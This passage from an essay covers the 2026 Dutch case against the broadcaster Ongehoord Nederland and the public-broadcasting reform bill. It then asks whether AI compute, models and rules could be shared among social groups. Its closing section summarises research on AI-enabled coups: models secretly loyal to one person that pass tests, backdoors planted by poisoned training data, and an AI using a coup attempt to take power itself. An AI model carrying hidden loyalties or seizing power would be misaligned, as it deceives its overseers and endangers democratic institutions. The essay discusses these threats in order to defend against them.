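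A month later, the Evaluatiecommissie NPO published *Focus op de kernwaarden* (2026), an evaluation of the whole public system with a separate chapter on ON. NPO and every broadcaster except ON accepted its findings. ON objected that the committee had extended the period under review without a formal decision. ON had based its self-evaluation on the original period, but the committee also considered events of 2025 and 2026, including a Media Authority decision that ON was still contesting. If ON describes the procedure correctly, its complaint was reasonable, but it does not answer the committee's findings.

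In July ON posted a panel discussion on YouTube that included a clip of Adolf Hitler attacking a "rootless international clique", meaning the Jews. According to DutchNews' *Far-right broadcaster ON switched off over licensing breaches* (2026), the panellists agreed that the "cosmopolitan elite" was essentially hostile to ordinary people, though they rejected Hitler's antisemitism. One panellist, ON's editor-in-chief Joost Niemöller, said that certain things Hitler had said were "simply very good", according to Nieuws.nl. He has since resigned.

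Letschert had rejected calls to take ON off the air on the grounds that a minister could not interfere with its editorial line. She changed her position when the Media Authority wrote to her around the beginning of September. DutchNews' *Minister given permission to axe far-right TV broadcaster* (2026) reports that the regulator called the July programme a turning point and no longer trusted ON to run its operations properly.

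### The notice of 8 September

On 8 September Letschert told ON and parliament that she was starting the procedure to withdraw the licence. The ministry's press release, published in Cultuurpers' *Minister plans to withdraw recognition of Ongehoord Nederland* (2026), gives three legal grounds, and the ministry claims that each would be enough on its own.

| Ground | Who must act first | What the minister can do | Complaint against ON |
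|---|---|---|---|
| Severe assessment by the regulator | Media Authority | She must withdraw the licence | Systematic breaches of the rules, unlawful use of public money, failure to meet journalistic standards, poor management |
| Failure to cooperate | NPO | She may withdraw it | Manifest and systematic unwillingness to cooperate, partly through breaches of the Journalistic Code |
| Two sanctions | Media Authority | She may withdraw it | The fine over the conflict of interest and the editorial charter, and a penalty order for giving incomplete information about its finances |

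Accounts of the two sanctions differ. The DutchNews report on the notice describes both as fines and attributes the second to breaches of the editorial code. The ministry and an earlier DutchNews report both describe one as a penalty order over financial records, which is probably correct. The ministry says two sanctions count if they fall within one year, whereas Gore-Langton says five years. ON's sanctions came within a year of each other, so they would meet either test.

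The table shows that Letschert could not have started this procedure without a finding by the Media Authority or a request from NPO. She made the same point in her letter to parliament, *Besluitvorming inzake aspirant-omroep Ongehoord Nederland* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), and added that she did not judge individual broadcasts or journalistic opinions.

The ministry claims that the law obliges Letschert to act on the Media Authority's assessment. If so, ON's reply to the minister can achieve little unless it persuades her that the regulator was wrong, though she has promised to consider it carefully before she decides. The dispute would then be about the quality of the regulator's findings, which a court could examine if ON appealed.

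### Rules of conduct or a dissenting voice?

Letschert presents the case as one about conduct. She said that broadcasters that spend taxpayers' money must follow clear rules, that there has to be a limit if they consistently fail to do so, and that her decision had "nothing to do with the views or the people that organisation represents". Some of the complaints support her. Every broadcaster has to account for its spending, whatever its politics, and anyone can check whether ON handed over complete financial records without considering its opinions.

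ON's director, Peter Vlemmix, said the notice made it a "very worrying day" for public broadcasting. He said he would defend the people who welcomed ON's views and the views of the right in general. He also accused the Media Authority of overlooking the improvements ON had made over the past year.

Pepijn van Houwelingen, a member of parliament for the far-right party Forum voor Democratie (FVD), raised a more specific objection. Van Houwelingen (2026), in *Het voorgenomen besluit om de licentie van Ongehoord Nederland in te trekken*, pointed out that Letschert had publicly called the Hitler programme reprehensible and scandalous. He asked whether the programme had played a part in her decision, and how she had made sure that her public verdict on its content did not affect that decision. Letschert (2026), in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, referred him on 2 November to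 the grounds in her September letter.

The procedure seems unlikely to have started in September without the programme. The Media Authority wrote to the minister a few weeks after the programme and called it a turning point, and Nieuws.nl reports that NPO made its request partly because of it. ON's finances and conflict of interest were already known by then, but in April the ministry was still looking for a house that would take ON in.

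This does not make the legal grounds a pretext. If an editor-in-chief praises parts of a Hitler speech on the broadcaster's own channel and nobody in the organization prevents it, the regulator can reasonably treat the programme as evidence about management. But the complaints about journalism cannot be wholly separate from content, because someone has to watch the programmes to decide whether ON mixed fact with opinion, and people who share ON's outlook may judge this differently.

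The procedure against ON starts only after a broadcast and gives ON a hearing, and ON can still go to court. These are better safeguards than those of the pre-war control commission, which acted mostly against the VARA.

A harder objection for the minister concerns ON's members. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Letschert negeert leden van ON!* (2026), members wanted to replace the board, but Letschert still meant to remove the whole broadcaster. The site campaigns against her, but she says the trouble lies in ON's organization and not in its views. If so, a new board might, depending on who joined it, solve the problem and let ON's supporters keep their broadcaster. However, ON had been under criticism since its first year and had had several chances to reform.

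### The hearing and the position in December

The Media Authority was meanwhile preparing a further sanction over the online programme, its spokesperson confirmed in October. ON replied in writing to the minister's notice in early November and explained its reply at the ministry on 11 November. Before the meeting, Vlemmix said ON had made a very strong case that there was no reason to withdraw its licence (Nieuws.nl, *Peter Vlemmix positief over gesprek met minister*). Afterwards he said officials had promised to weigh the matter very carefully but would not give a date for a decision (Nieuws.nl, *Besluit over vergunning ON! nog zonder datum*).

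On 2 December ON appointed Joyce Scheepmaker-Vastenhouw as interim director. She represented FVD in the provincial parliament of North Holland from 2019 to 2023 and works for the party as a personnel adviser. Her appointment is unlikely to reassure a regulator that had fined ON over a presenter's political office, though an administrator's party ties differ from a journalist's.

Letschert had still not made a final decision almost three months after her notice. ON kept its licence and could go to court if she withdrew it.

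### The Eurovision dispute

NPO failed to expel ON in 2023 because the state secretary would not agree. The associations also limited what NPO could do. In the autumn of 2026 they refused to cooperate in the Eurovision Song Contest, and NPO withdrew.

NPO wanted to take part, but it needed an association to organize the Dutch entry. It coordinates the channels, while the associations make most of the programmes. One willing association might have been enough, so the associations could block participation only if they all refused. Under the Television Decree of 1956, by contrast, any one of them could block the joint programme.

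The law is of little use against such a refusal. NPO can ask the minister to revoke the licence of a broadcaster that does not cooperate, as it did with ON, which stood alone. But if it asked her to remove all the associations, almost nobody would be left to fill the channels, so the associations can stop a joint project together without much risk.

The minister and the associations therefore each have a veto. The minister has the final say, subject to the courts, on whether a broadcaster stays in the system. The associations decide whether to make a programme, and NPO can press them but cannot easily make it without them. No bloc of viewers or members has its own veto, although the leaders of the pillars had justified the system as a way of protecting such blocs.

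### The bill of 11 September

The plan to reform the system predates the case against ON. Letschert's predecessor sent parliament an outline in April 2025, and a majority supported its main points. A two-year extension of the broadcasters' recognition then gave the government time to write the law. The current period ends on 31 December 2028, according to the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2025). On 11 September 2026 Letschert opened the bill to public consultation. The Ministerie van OCW's *Internetconsultatie wetsvoorstel hervorming landelijke publieke omroep* (2026) argues that only a simpler system, built around the joint public task, can keep up with changes in society and the media.

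Four broadcasting houses would replace the eleven broadcasters from 2029. NOS and NTR would merge under the name NOS. The houses could keep old names or choose new ones. They would have more say over their programmes as NPO's coordinating role shrank. Letschert thinks the present system has too many boards and too much internal competition.

The government has not yet decided which broadcasters go into which house, but they have stated their own preferences:

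| Proposed house | Broadcasters |
|---|---|
| A | KRO-NCRV, Max and WNL |
| B | EO, VPRO and Human |
| C | AVROTROS and PowNed |
| D | BNNVARA and Zwart |

The letters in the table only distinguish the groups. Zwart must win a permanent licence before it can join a house. Of the eleven broadcasters, only ON is missing from the list.

The broadcasters are grouped partly for practical reasons. The conservative Protestant EO now wants to share a house with the humanist broadcaster Human and the VPRO, which gave up its church ties long ago. KRO and NCRV, the old partners at Huizen, would share a house with a broadcaster for older people.

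The bill would also abolish the membership requirement. Under the 2025 outline from the Ministerie van OCW, a house could instead show its roots in society in several ways. No new broadcasters could join, and the government could no longer expel existing ones, although the regulator could still act against wrongdoing. The ministry's letter of May 2025, *Toekomst mediabeleid*, described this as closing the system to new organizations while opening it to new voices. A new group would get on the air by persuading a house to broadcast it.

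The bill makes the decision on ON more important. Under the present rules a broadcaster must reapply for each period, so neither its admission nor its removal need be final. If the bill becomes law, ON could not return as a separate broadcaster after losing its place, and if it were still in the system in 2029, the procedure Letschert is now using would no longer exist. The plan for a closed system had been public for more than a year when she published the two proposals within three days of each other, so the timing alone is not evidence that she designed the closed system to keep ON out.

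### The regulator's objections

The 2025 letter promised more effective external supervision, and the government presents a stronger regulator as part of the reform. The Media Authority doubts that the reform would strengthen it. Villamedia's *Hervorming publieke omroep* (2026) reports that the authority accepted the need for reform but criticized the bill for relying too much on self-regulation. The authority thought the broadcasters would largely set their own standards and outsiders would have too little opportunity to notice problems early.

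Amma Asante, chair of the Media Authority, cited Ongehoord Nederland and the findings of the Van Rijn committee, which had investigated misconduct at the public broadcasters. She wanted clear rules, a strong regulator, and more checks and balances rather than fewer. The Media Authority also found a lack of concrete measures to protect public broadcasting against the growing power of online platforms.

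The regulator's objection is sound, even though it is asking for more power for itself. Without the threat of removal, it would have only fines and orders to enforce the rules, and ON's case suggests that a broadcaster can receive both and still not satisfy the regulator. A closed system needs stricter supervision than an open one because no newcomer can replace a house that performs badly.

The counterargument is that a future minister with a compliant regulator might threaten to remove a broadcaster merely for criticizing the government. Giving up the power of removal would protect good and bad broadcasters alike. NTR complained more narrowly that the bill does not recognize culture as a task of the merged NOS.

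After the consultation, the bill goes to the Council of State for advice and then to both houses of parliament, so its contents may still change.

### The 50,000-member rule

The present law stays in force until parliament replaces it. The Media Authority would therefore have to count members before the next recognition period, even though the government plans to make membership irrelevant when that period begins. Broadcasters would have to spend money recruiting members the new law would not require.

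To prevent this, the left-wing party PRO and the liberal VVD proposed an amendment to drop the 50,000-member requirement. Helt reported on 3 December 2026 that D66 and JA21 also supported it, which would give it a majority in the Lower House. Letschert had suggested an amendment during a debate in September, and wrote on 2 December that she supported the proposal. The House had not yet voted when Helt reported this, so the requirement was still law.

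The amendment keeps the 100,000-member requirement for merged broadcasters. Mohammed Mohandis of PRO explained that this requirement was not the problem, since the large broadcasters always met it. He wanted to spare the smaller ones the effort of reaching 100,000 members.

ON may be one of them, since De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that it has 34,000 members, 16,000 fewer than it would need. If the figure is right and ON could not recruit the rest, the old rule would probably have removed it at the next count, without anyone having to judge its programmes or management. Dropping the rule ends the only test of ON's place that did not depend on an official's opinion of how it behaved.

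Dommering's criticism of using membership to measure support was strongest when the programme guides had a monopoly on complete listings. A person who paid ON in 2026 could find the listings for free, so the payment was better evidence of support than an AVRO subscription had been in 1970. Politicians are dropping the membership measure when it may be a better sign of support than it used to be, although it covers fewer people.

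### External pluralism without members or entry

With four houses, the Netherlands would still have several independent broadcasters, so Dommering's argument that no government could capture them all at once would still apply. The bill may also strengthen this protection, since a minister could no longer remove a house.

It is less certain that the houses will keep separate outlooks. In a debate on the 2027 media budget, Martin Bosma of the far-right PVV asked whether a house could choose to represent only one current of opinion. De Dagelijkse Standaard, citing the trade publication Spreekbuis.nl, quotes Letschert as answering that each house is responsible for pluriformity and that the houses also share this responsibility. If the quotation is accurate, each house would have to represent a range of views, which would make the four houses more like small BBCs than like the associations of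 1930.

This can be defended, since few Dutch people still belong to a bloc that wants its own broadcaster, and anyone with an unusual opinion can publish it online without a licence. ON broadcast its most notorious programme on YouTube. Public money is now the scarce resource, and it may be fairer to require each house that receives it to serve a wide public than to divide it among groups by a membership count that most citizens ignore.

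But the bill keeps the old divisions in one respect, because it reserves that money for organizations already in the system. Each of the four proposed houses contains at least one of the five associations that shared airtime in 1930, or its successor. The system was similarly closed from 1930 until the offshore stations forced it open, after which newcomers could prove their support by recruiting members.

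A movement that arose after 2029 could not gain a place by recruiting a set number of members. It would have to convince the board of an existing house, whose broadcasters might be its rivals, that it deserved some of their airtime and money. The present broadcasters have already had to choose partners, and none of the four groups includes ON.

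## Dividing computing power and models among social groups

The Dutch state could divide radio because transmitter hours were scarce and easy to count, and because an association could make good use of a single evening. No published proposal for AI appears to take Dutch broadcasting as its model. The economist Weyl (2022) comes closest in *Why I Am a Pluralist*, where he lists Holland with Belgium, Switzerland and Lebanon among the countries that balance power along historical lines of division. He wants information technology to support a society made up of many groups. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) instead proposes checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and AI systems, which it treats as a fourth actor in society. Under that proposal, Catholics, socialists and liberals would all count as "people" and would not receive separate shares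 of power.

Several recent projects and proposals contain parts of the Dutch arrangement. A Dutch-style scheme for chatbots could divide the compute, the models or the rules the models follow. Compute is the processor capacity used to train and run AI models. To train a model, thousands of accelerators, chips built for this kind of arithmetic, process an enormous amount of text for weeks or months. The trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which anyone who has the file and enough chips can run. The developer then uses further training and written instructions to set the model's rules, such as which requests it refuses and how it answers questions about religion or politics.

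### Public computing time

Governments already hand out compute, though not to social groups. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions, runs the national supercomputer, Snellius. Researchers apply for time project by project and explain how they will use it. A broadcasting association, by contrast, had a standing share of airtime and decided for itself how to fill it.

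Monterie (2026), in *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*, reports that the Europa consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June. This European contest is meant to produce an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters. If the consortium succeeds, every group in Europe could use the same model, made by the consortium alone.

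### A cluster of 10,000 accelerators

If a government built a public cluster of 10,000 accelerator chips and divided it as the Airtime Decree divided radio in 1930, four large holders would each get 20%, or 2,000 chips. A joint programme would get 15%, or 1,500 chips, and small groups would share the remaining 500.

How long would one large holder need to train a model at the frontier, meaning one comparable to the most advanced models? The answer depends on three assumptions:

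- Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022.
- Training uses 40% of that speed on average, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.
- A frontier run takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about what the research institute Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. The largest runs of 2026 probably take more.

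The holder's 2,000 chips would then perform 2,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year. At that rate, 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 20 years. Chips two and a half times as fast would cut this to eight years, but the model would be far out of date by then.

Smaller jobs, such as adapting an existing model, are more realistic. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). The table uses this rule to compare training a model of 400 billion parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens with adapting it on a billion tokens of a group's own text.

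| Job | Operations | Whole cluster | One 20% holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a finished model | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Train a 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3½ months | 17 months |
| Train at frontier scale | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 4 years | 20 years |

The adaptation would take longer in practice, because developers repeat it many times and first need to collect suitable text. But the difference between the rows is so large that errors in the assumptions hardly matter. A fifth of this cluster is more than enough to adapt an existing model, but far too little to train a leading one.

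Taking turns would work better than splitting the chips. If each large holder had the whole cluster for three and a half months, the four would finish their 400-billion-parameter models after about 3½, 7, 10 and 14 months. If they all trained at once on their own 2,000 chips, nobody would finish before month 17. The holders would fight over the order, because a model loses value as newer ones appear. They could draw lots, as the Radio Council did for election slots. However, nobody could use the cluster to serve the public while one holder was training on all of it.

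The holders could also pool their shares, train one model together and adapt it separately. This would be the cheapest way to give each of them a good model, but it would require a much larger joint programme than the Dutch ever accepted. Nearly all the compute would go to the joint model, and the holders would have to agree on its training text before any of them could adapt it. The KRO and the NCRV avoided that kind of negotiation by keeping Huizen.

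### Running a finished model

Running a model is much more like broadcasting. A server with eight chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold a compressed copy of a 400-billion-parameter model. A holder of 2,000 such chips could therefore run 250 copies, each with its own instructions.

If each copy produced 1,000 tokens a second across all its users, and an average answer took 500 tokens, the holder could give about 43 million answers a day, or 12 for each of the roughly 3.6 million people in a fifth of the Dutch population. With their 5%, the small groups could give a quarter as many answers, of the same quality. A group that loses half its chips can serve half as many people, much as a broadcasting association that lost half its airtime could make half as many programmes.

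This holds for short questions. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use a million tokens on one job, so the same 2,000 chips could process only about 21,600 such jobs a day. If people come to rely on agents, shares of the computing power used to run models could become as contested as airtime was.

Some groups may not need a share of computing power if they can run models at home. The political scientist Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that Nvidia and Microsoft announced a laptop chip in May that can run a 120-billion-parameter model. She warns that running a model at home does not settle who is in control, since the company that made an agent can still write and revise its permissions.

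### GPT-NL

Unlike airtime, a finished model can be copied. If a developer publishes the weights, every group can have the whole model, so there is nothing to divide. Groups could instead share control over how developers build the model and who may use it.

GPT-NL is a Dutch public project of this kind. The research institute TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute have been building the Dutch language model since 2023. According to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026), they trained it on the Snellius supercomputer in 2025, using only lawfully obtained data. The state contributed 13.5 million euros, and TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) puts the team at about 25 people.

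Organizations that supply text can join a Content Board, which gives them a voice in the model's future, according to TNO's *GPT‑NL*. They also receive part of the revenue. The national library has sat on the board since 2024, according to CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026). Earlier contributors included the Dutch central bank and the Utrecht archives, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The commercial news publishers then licensed their archives collectively. The Dutch technology site IO+ reports that this included more than 30 national and regional titles, and that the ANP news agency also joined.

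The Content Board looks a little like an association of associations, but its members belong to it because they own text. A newspaper publisher has a place because of its archive, regardless of how many people agree with its papers. A church or union with a large following but no useful archive would have no obvious way to join. The members also share a single model, which makes GPT-NL closer to the national broadcaster that the state commission proposed in 1926 than to the five separate associations.

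Leaving GPT-NL is harder than leaving the radio was. An association could simply stop broadcasting, but a model trained on a contributor's material still reflects that material after the contributor withdraws. The team first planned to let contributors join and leave whenever they liked, but it cannot retrain the whole model each time one withdraws. TNO now offers either to try to keep the contributor's material out of the model's answers or to keep paying the contributor until a new version replaces the old one.

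Users have more freedom than contributors. Organizations can run GPT-NL on their own computers and adapt it, and the forensic institute is training it further on forensic data. But the weights are distributed under a controlled licence, so TNO knows who has them. NL Times' *Dutch government agencies to pilot homegrown AI model GPT-NL* reports that private users will not have access, so a group of citizens would first have to form an organization to use the model.

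GPT-NL's first five pilots, which started in February 2026, all involved organizations close to the project. The Ministry of the Interior paid for three, and TNO and the forensic institute ran the others (Computer Weekly, *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*, 2026). The pilots include an assistant for municipalities and a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. The government says public services come first and commercial uses later (Digital Government, *GPT-NL preparing for next phase*, 2026). TNO planned a wider roll-out for the second half of the year, and in November it was still testing the model in the newsroom of the publisher DPG Media.

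It is also unclear how many people would choose GPT-NL. Its team says it summarizes better than GPT-3, but that model dates from 2020 and is a low standard in 2026. TNO's own staff follow the rule "Copilot, unless", meaning they use Microsoft's assistant unless the information is too sensitive. GPT-NL has had strong competitors from the start, unlike the broadcasting associations before RTL.

The project may help other groups most through its data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 36 billion Dutch tokens that anyone may reuse, even commercially. All the groups can use the whole collection at the same time. It is only about a quarter of 1% of the 15 trillion tokens in the example above, so a group could use it to improve a model's Dutch but would need much more text to train a large model from scratch.

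### Trusts and local stewards

Other proposals focus on ownership. The American senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax that would transfer half the equity in US-based AI companies to a new sovereign wealth fund. The fund would share in the profits and could veto decisions about the technology. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* doubts that a large public stake would achieve what its supporters want, because the very rich have so much political power in the United States. It suggests purpose trusts instead, so that different priorities and approaches could coexist. These trusts hold property for a stated aim and have no private owners.

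The effect would depend on what each trust owned. If several trusts held shares in one company, they would have to agree on one set of products, as the associations would have had to under the 1926 plan. If each trust owned a separate company, a Catholic trust and a trade union trust could build quite different models, but each would have to pay for its own training. Judging by the 20-year estimate above, that could be expensive. Both the Sanders plan and the trusts were still proposals in 2026.

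Stanger's plan most resembles the Dutch associations. She proposes a federation of local institutions, each with its own AI system accountable to its own community. She borrows the idea of the "Kami", a small AI system tied to one place or community, from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. In her example, a county historical society runs a Kami that draws on a century of local records. When a resident asks about her grandmother's farm, each answer cites the box and folder it came from. The Kami has a three-year charter and a compute limit, and it shuts down on schedule unless the society's board renews it.

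A Kami's limited compute resembles a share of airtime, and its charter resembles a broadcaster's five-year recognition. But a minister decides on renewal in the Netherlands, while the community's own board decides for a Kami. That protects the Kami from the government, though a board could also keep renewing a bad Kami's charter.

Stanger wants libraries to take the lead. The United States has about 9,000 public library systems, which people still trust and which already lend to one another without a company in charge. Union branches, congregations, tribal nations and community foundations could follow. She rejects universities for this role because many depend on AI companies for computing power and research credits, and so could not easily make rules that constrain those companies.

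Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, which charities could pay. That is about $10 million per institution. At an assumed $40,000 per installed accelerator, $10 million would buy 250 chips, enough to run about 31 copies of a 400-billion-parameter model. Training such a model from scratch on those chips would take more than eleven years. The founding institutions would therefore have to adapt a model that someone else had trained, and Stanger does not say whose.

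Her full federal version would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. A tenth of the lower figure would buy about 125,000 chips at the same price, enough to complete the assumed frontier training run in about four months. So the federation could afford its own frontier model only under the full version, and only if its members trained it together.

She writes that none of this is hypothetical, because Taiwan already works this way, but her main Taiwanese example supports a narrower claim. In 2024 the government recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes. Nearly nine in ten supported making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and the government soon put some of their concerns into law. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help write rules for technology companies, but not that a library can run an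 AI system well or that enough readers would prefer it to a commercial one.

### The rules a model follows

Groups could differ most easily in the rules they set, since one model can follow many sets of instructions. Researchers call the aim of serving people with different values "pluralistic alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do it. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, take on a particular outlook when asked, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would.

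Asked whether shops should open on Sundays, a model of the first kind would explain the main positions, much as a balanced national broadcaster would. A steerable model, the second kind, would answer an orthodox Protestant user from an orthodox Protestant point of view if the user wished. If 30% of the Dutch opposed Sunday opening, 30% of the answers from a model of the third kind would oppose it too. This is the purest form of proportionality, but it makes little sense for a single user, who would get one of the positions more or less at random.

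Steerable models come closest to external pluralism, and people can already ask commercial chatbots to answer from a given point of view. But the company decides which outlooks its model will take on and how far the model will go, and it can change these limits at any time. A Catholic group that relies on a setting in a company's chatbot is in a weaker position than the KRO was, because the KRO had its own staff and income and a legal right to its broadcasting hours.

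Companies have asked the public to help write these rules. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, Meta tried citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research on democratic methods. Cohen and Suzor doubt that this spreads much power, because the company chooses the participants and the questions and decides which answers to act on. The participants may also not include everyone the model affects, especially when its uses keep changing.

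Stanger sees the same weakness in Facebook's Oversight Board, which Facebook set up in 2020 to review its content decisions and which received more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. Cohen and Suzor would add outside pressure to consultation. They want affected groups to be able to organize, get independent information and challenge a company's decisions in a system that separates powers.

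A group that holds the weights of an open-weight model can change the model's rules without the company's permission. It can also remove safeguards that nearly everyone wants, such as refusals to help make a biological weapon. Stanger would require users of the most dangerous capabilities to prove their identity and location, and would leave other capabilities open to everyone. Some shared authority would have to decide what counts as dangerous. The pre-war control commission is a poor model, because it had no socialist member and acted mostly against the VARA. A shared limit on AI would be easier to defend if it covered a short list of dangers and every large holder had a seat on the body that applied it.

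The table sets three of these arrangements beside the Dutch associations under the Act of 1967.

| | Dutch associations | GPT-NL | Stanger's stewards | Steerable commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Hours according to size class | None, one model for all | Limited compute for each | None |
| Freedom over content | Wide, with checks after broadcast | Contributors choose what text to supply, and users can adapt the model | Local board sets the rules | Whatever the company allows |
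| Umbrella body | NOS | TNO, SURF and the forensic institute | No central owner, open protocols | The company |
| Entry | 15,000 members on trial, then 100,000 | Supply text or obtain a licence | No fixed rule | Open an account |
| Funding | Licence fee and advertising | State grant and paying customers | Charities, later public money | Sales and investors |

Only the stewards would have both a share and control over content. They are also the only ones in the table that did not exist in 2026.

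### Who the groups would be

In 1930 the Dutch government could identify the social groups by looking at who was already broadcasting, and a family usually joined organizations from a single bloc. Few people now live that way. One person may be a Catholic, a nurse, a union member and a Frisian speaker, and may want a different kind of AI model for each part of life.

Weyl considers this a reason to recognize more groups. He argues that the thinking behind power-sharing in countries like the Netherlands often treats the groups as fixed, and that pluralism will not survive unless the list of groups changes as society does. He also wants rules that do not favour any one group, and groups that answer to their own members. He thinks modern network theory and algorithms can handle the complexity.

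Dutch history supports him on the danger of a fixed list, which kept newcomers out until the pirate stations forced it open. But someone still has to decide how the list changes, and using an algorithm would only move the argument to the people who choose its data and thresholds. For example, it might recognize a group whose members often talk to one another online and miss one whose members meet at church.

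The existing institutions that Stanger prefers would avoid some of these problems because they already have boards, buildings and legal duties. Libraries are an odd choice for external pluralism, though, because a town's library serves everyone. Its board would have to balance the views of all residents, like a small public broadcaster, while a union branch or a congregation could openly take a side. Someone would also have to choose the first 100 to 150 institutions from thousands of candidates. If charities paid, they would hold much of the power over admission that Dutch ministers had.

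Language may be the easiest way to define a group. Speakers of Dutch or Frisian share an interest in a model that writes their language well, they are easy to identify, and a model can serve them well without being worse for anyone else. But people who share a language may still differ in religion and politics, so a language community would face the old Dutch dispute over outlook within its own model.

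### Counting support

If the groups received unequal shares, someone would have to measure their support. An AI scheme could repeat the Dutch mistake of counting programme-guide subscribers as supporters if it counted everyone who signed up for a cheap bundle of services. Counting how often people used each group's model would be easy, but it would reward the models that people found most entertaining or flattering, a new kind of *vertrossing*. AI programs could also pose as users, so the count would need some proof that each user was a person.

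A vote, like the one Nagel proposed for broadcasting, would be more direct. Every few years, each citizen could vote for one group's model. A citizen who is Catholic, a nurse and a union member would have to choose one of those groups, unless the rules allowed people to split their vote.

Simple votes do not measure how much people care. Weyl helped to develop quadratic voting, in which people spend credits on votes and the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes. Three votes for one option take nine credits. If 100 members of a small church spend nine credits each to get compute for their own model, they cast 300 votes and beat 250 mild opponents who spend one credit each. But if those 250 people also feel strongly and spend nine credits each, they cast 750 votes and the church gets nothing. Cohen and Suzor make the general argument that quadratic voting does not restrain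 a majority that is strongly opposed to equal treatment. The equal division of Dutch airtime in 1930 gave a recognized minority its hours however the majority felt.

A lottery would avoid counting groups. The 447 people in Taiwan represented the population by age, region and other characteristics, and no organization had to speak for them. Lotteries work well for a single decision, such as how to label advertisements, but less well for running a model for years, paying for it and answering complaints, which is a job for an organization.

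Cohen and Suzor argue that organizations also matter because people who want to challenge a company need to pool their money and knowledge. But a group that rents its computing power from the company it criticizes would be in much the same position as the universities Stanger rejects.

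## Whether divided control of AI would stop a takeover

Seizing a country has always required many helpers. Soldiers had to occupy the ministries, officials had to carry out the new orders, and any of them could refuse or warn the government. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do the helpers' work, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to overthrow an established democracy. The argument concerns systems that outperform people at most tasks, not the chatbots of 2025.

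Sharing AI among social groups, as the Dutch shared radio, might make a takeover harder. That depends on whether one group's AI would be enough to defeat the other groups, and on whether a single event could put every group's systems under the same control.

### How a few people could take power

Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to a takeover. In the most visible one, a head of government or a general replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Leaders know that a human officer may refuse to fire on a crowd. Drones and AI agents would refuse only if their developers had trained them to.

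The head of an AI company could also have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in every test. Military robots running such a model might pass the army's security checks and then carry out a coup once deployed.

In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee considers how someone might plant such a loyalty. An outsider with no access to the company could leave poisoned text where a developer will collect it for training. But the attacker would see little of the training and could probably plant only a simple backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Attackers could also tamper with the tools and document stores around a model, which may receive less scrutiny. Banerjee rates AI research agents as the greatest risk, because capable agents could invent new backdoors on somebody's behalf.

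The third route is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials might be the only people who can use systems that surpass humans at hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion. They could use these systems to build up their power until a coup became possible.

### Remedies and replies

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

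On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Davidson said the aim was for AI systems to follow the law and the company's rules, not just the commands of a chief executive or president, and to report suspicious activity to several powerful people. By the time AI development became very fast, these systems would already be maintaining a balance of power.

Two of the remedies, sharing models and buying from several suppliers, already divide control, although the obvious candidates to share it are companies and branches of government. A Dutch-style scheme would add churches, unions and other associations, whose leaders are not appointed by ministers or companies.

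Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model in April 2026 partly tested the argument. Stanger writes that the company declined to release the model publicly and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a May 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, mainly because plotters would need fewer people to disrupt chosen targets. The post describes Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for strengthening defenders first, as a useful precedent, but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who gets the technology and can therefore defend themselves.

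A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the AI had aims of its own, it could use the attempt to take power for itself, which makes preventing such attempts more important.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found recurring features that help authoritarian rule under any regime, such as merging large stores of data and integrating administrative and military systems. These features did not necessarily involve highly accurate or advanced AI. A scheme that divided control of only the most advanced models could therefore miss a government that merged its police, tax and health records and searched them with ordinary software.

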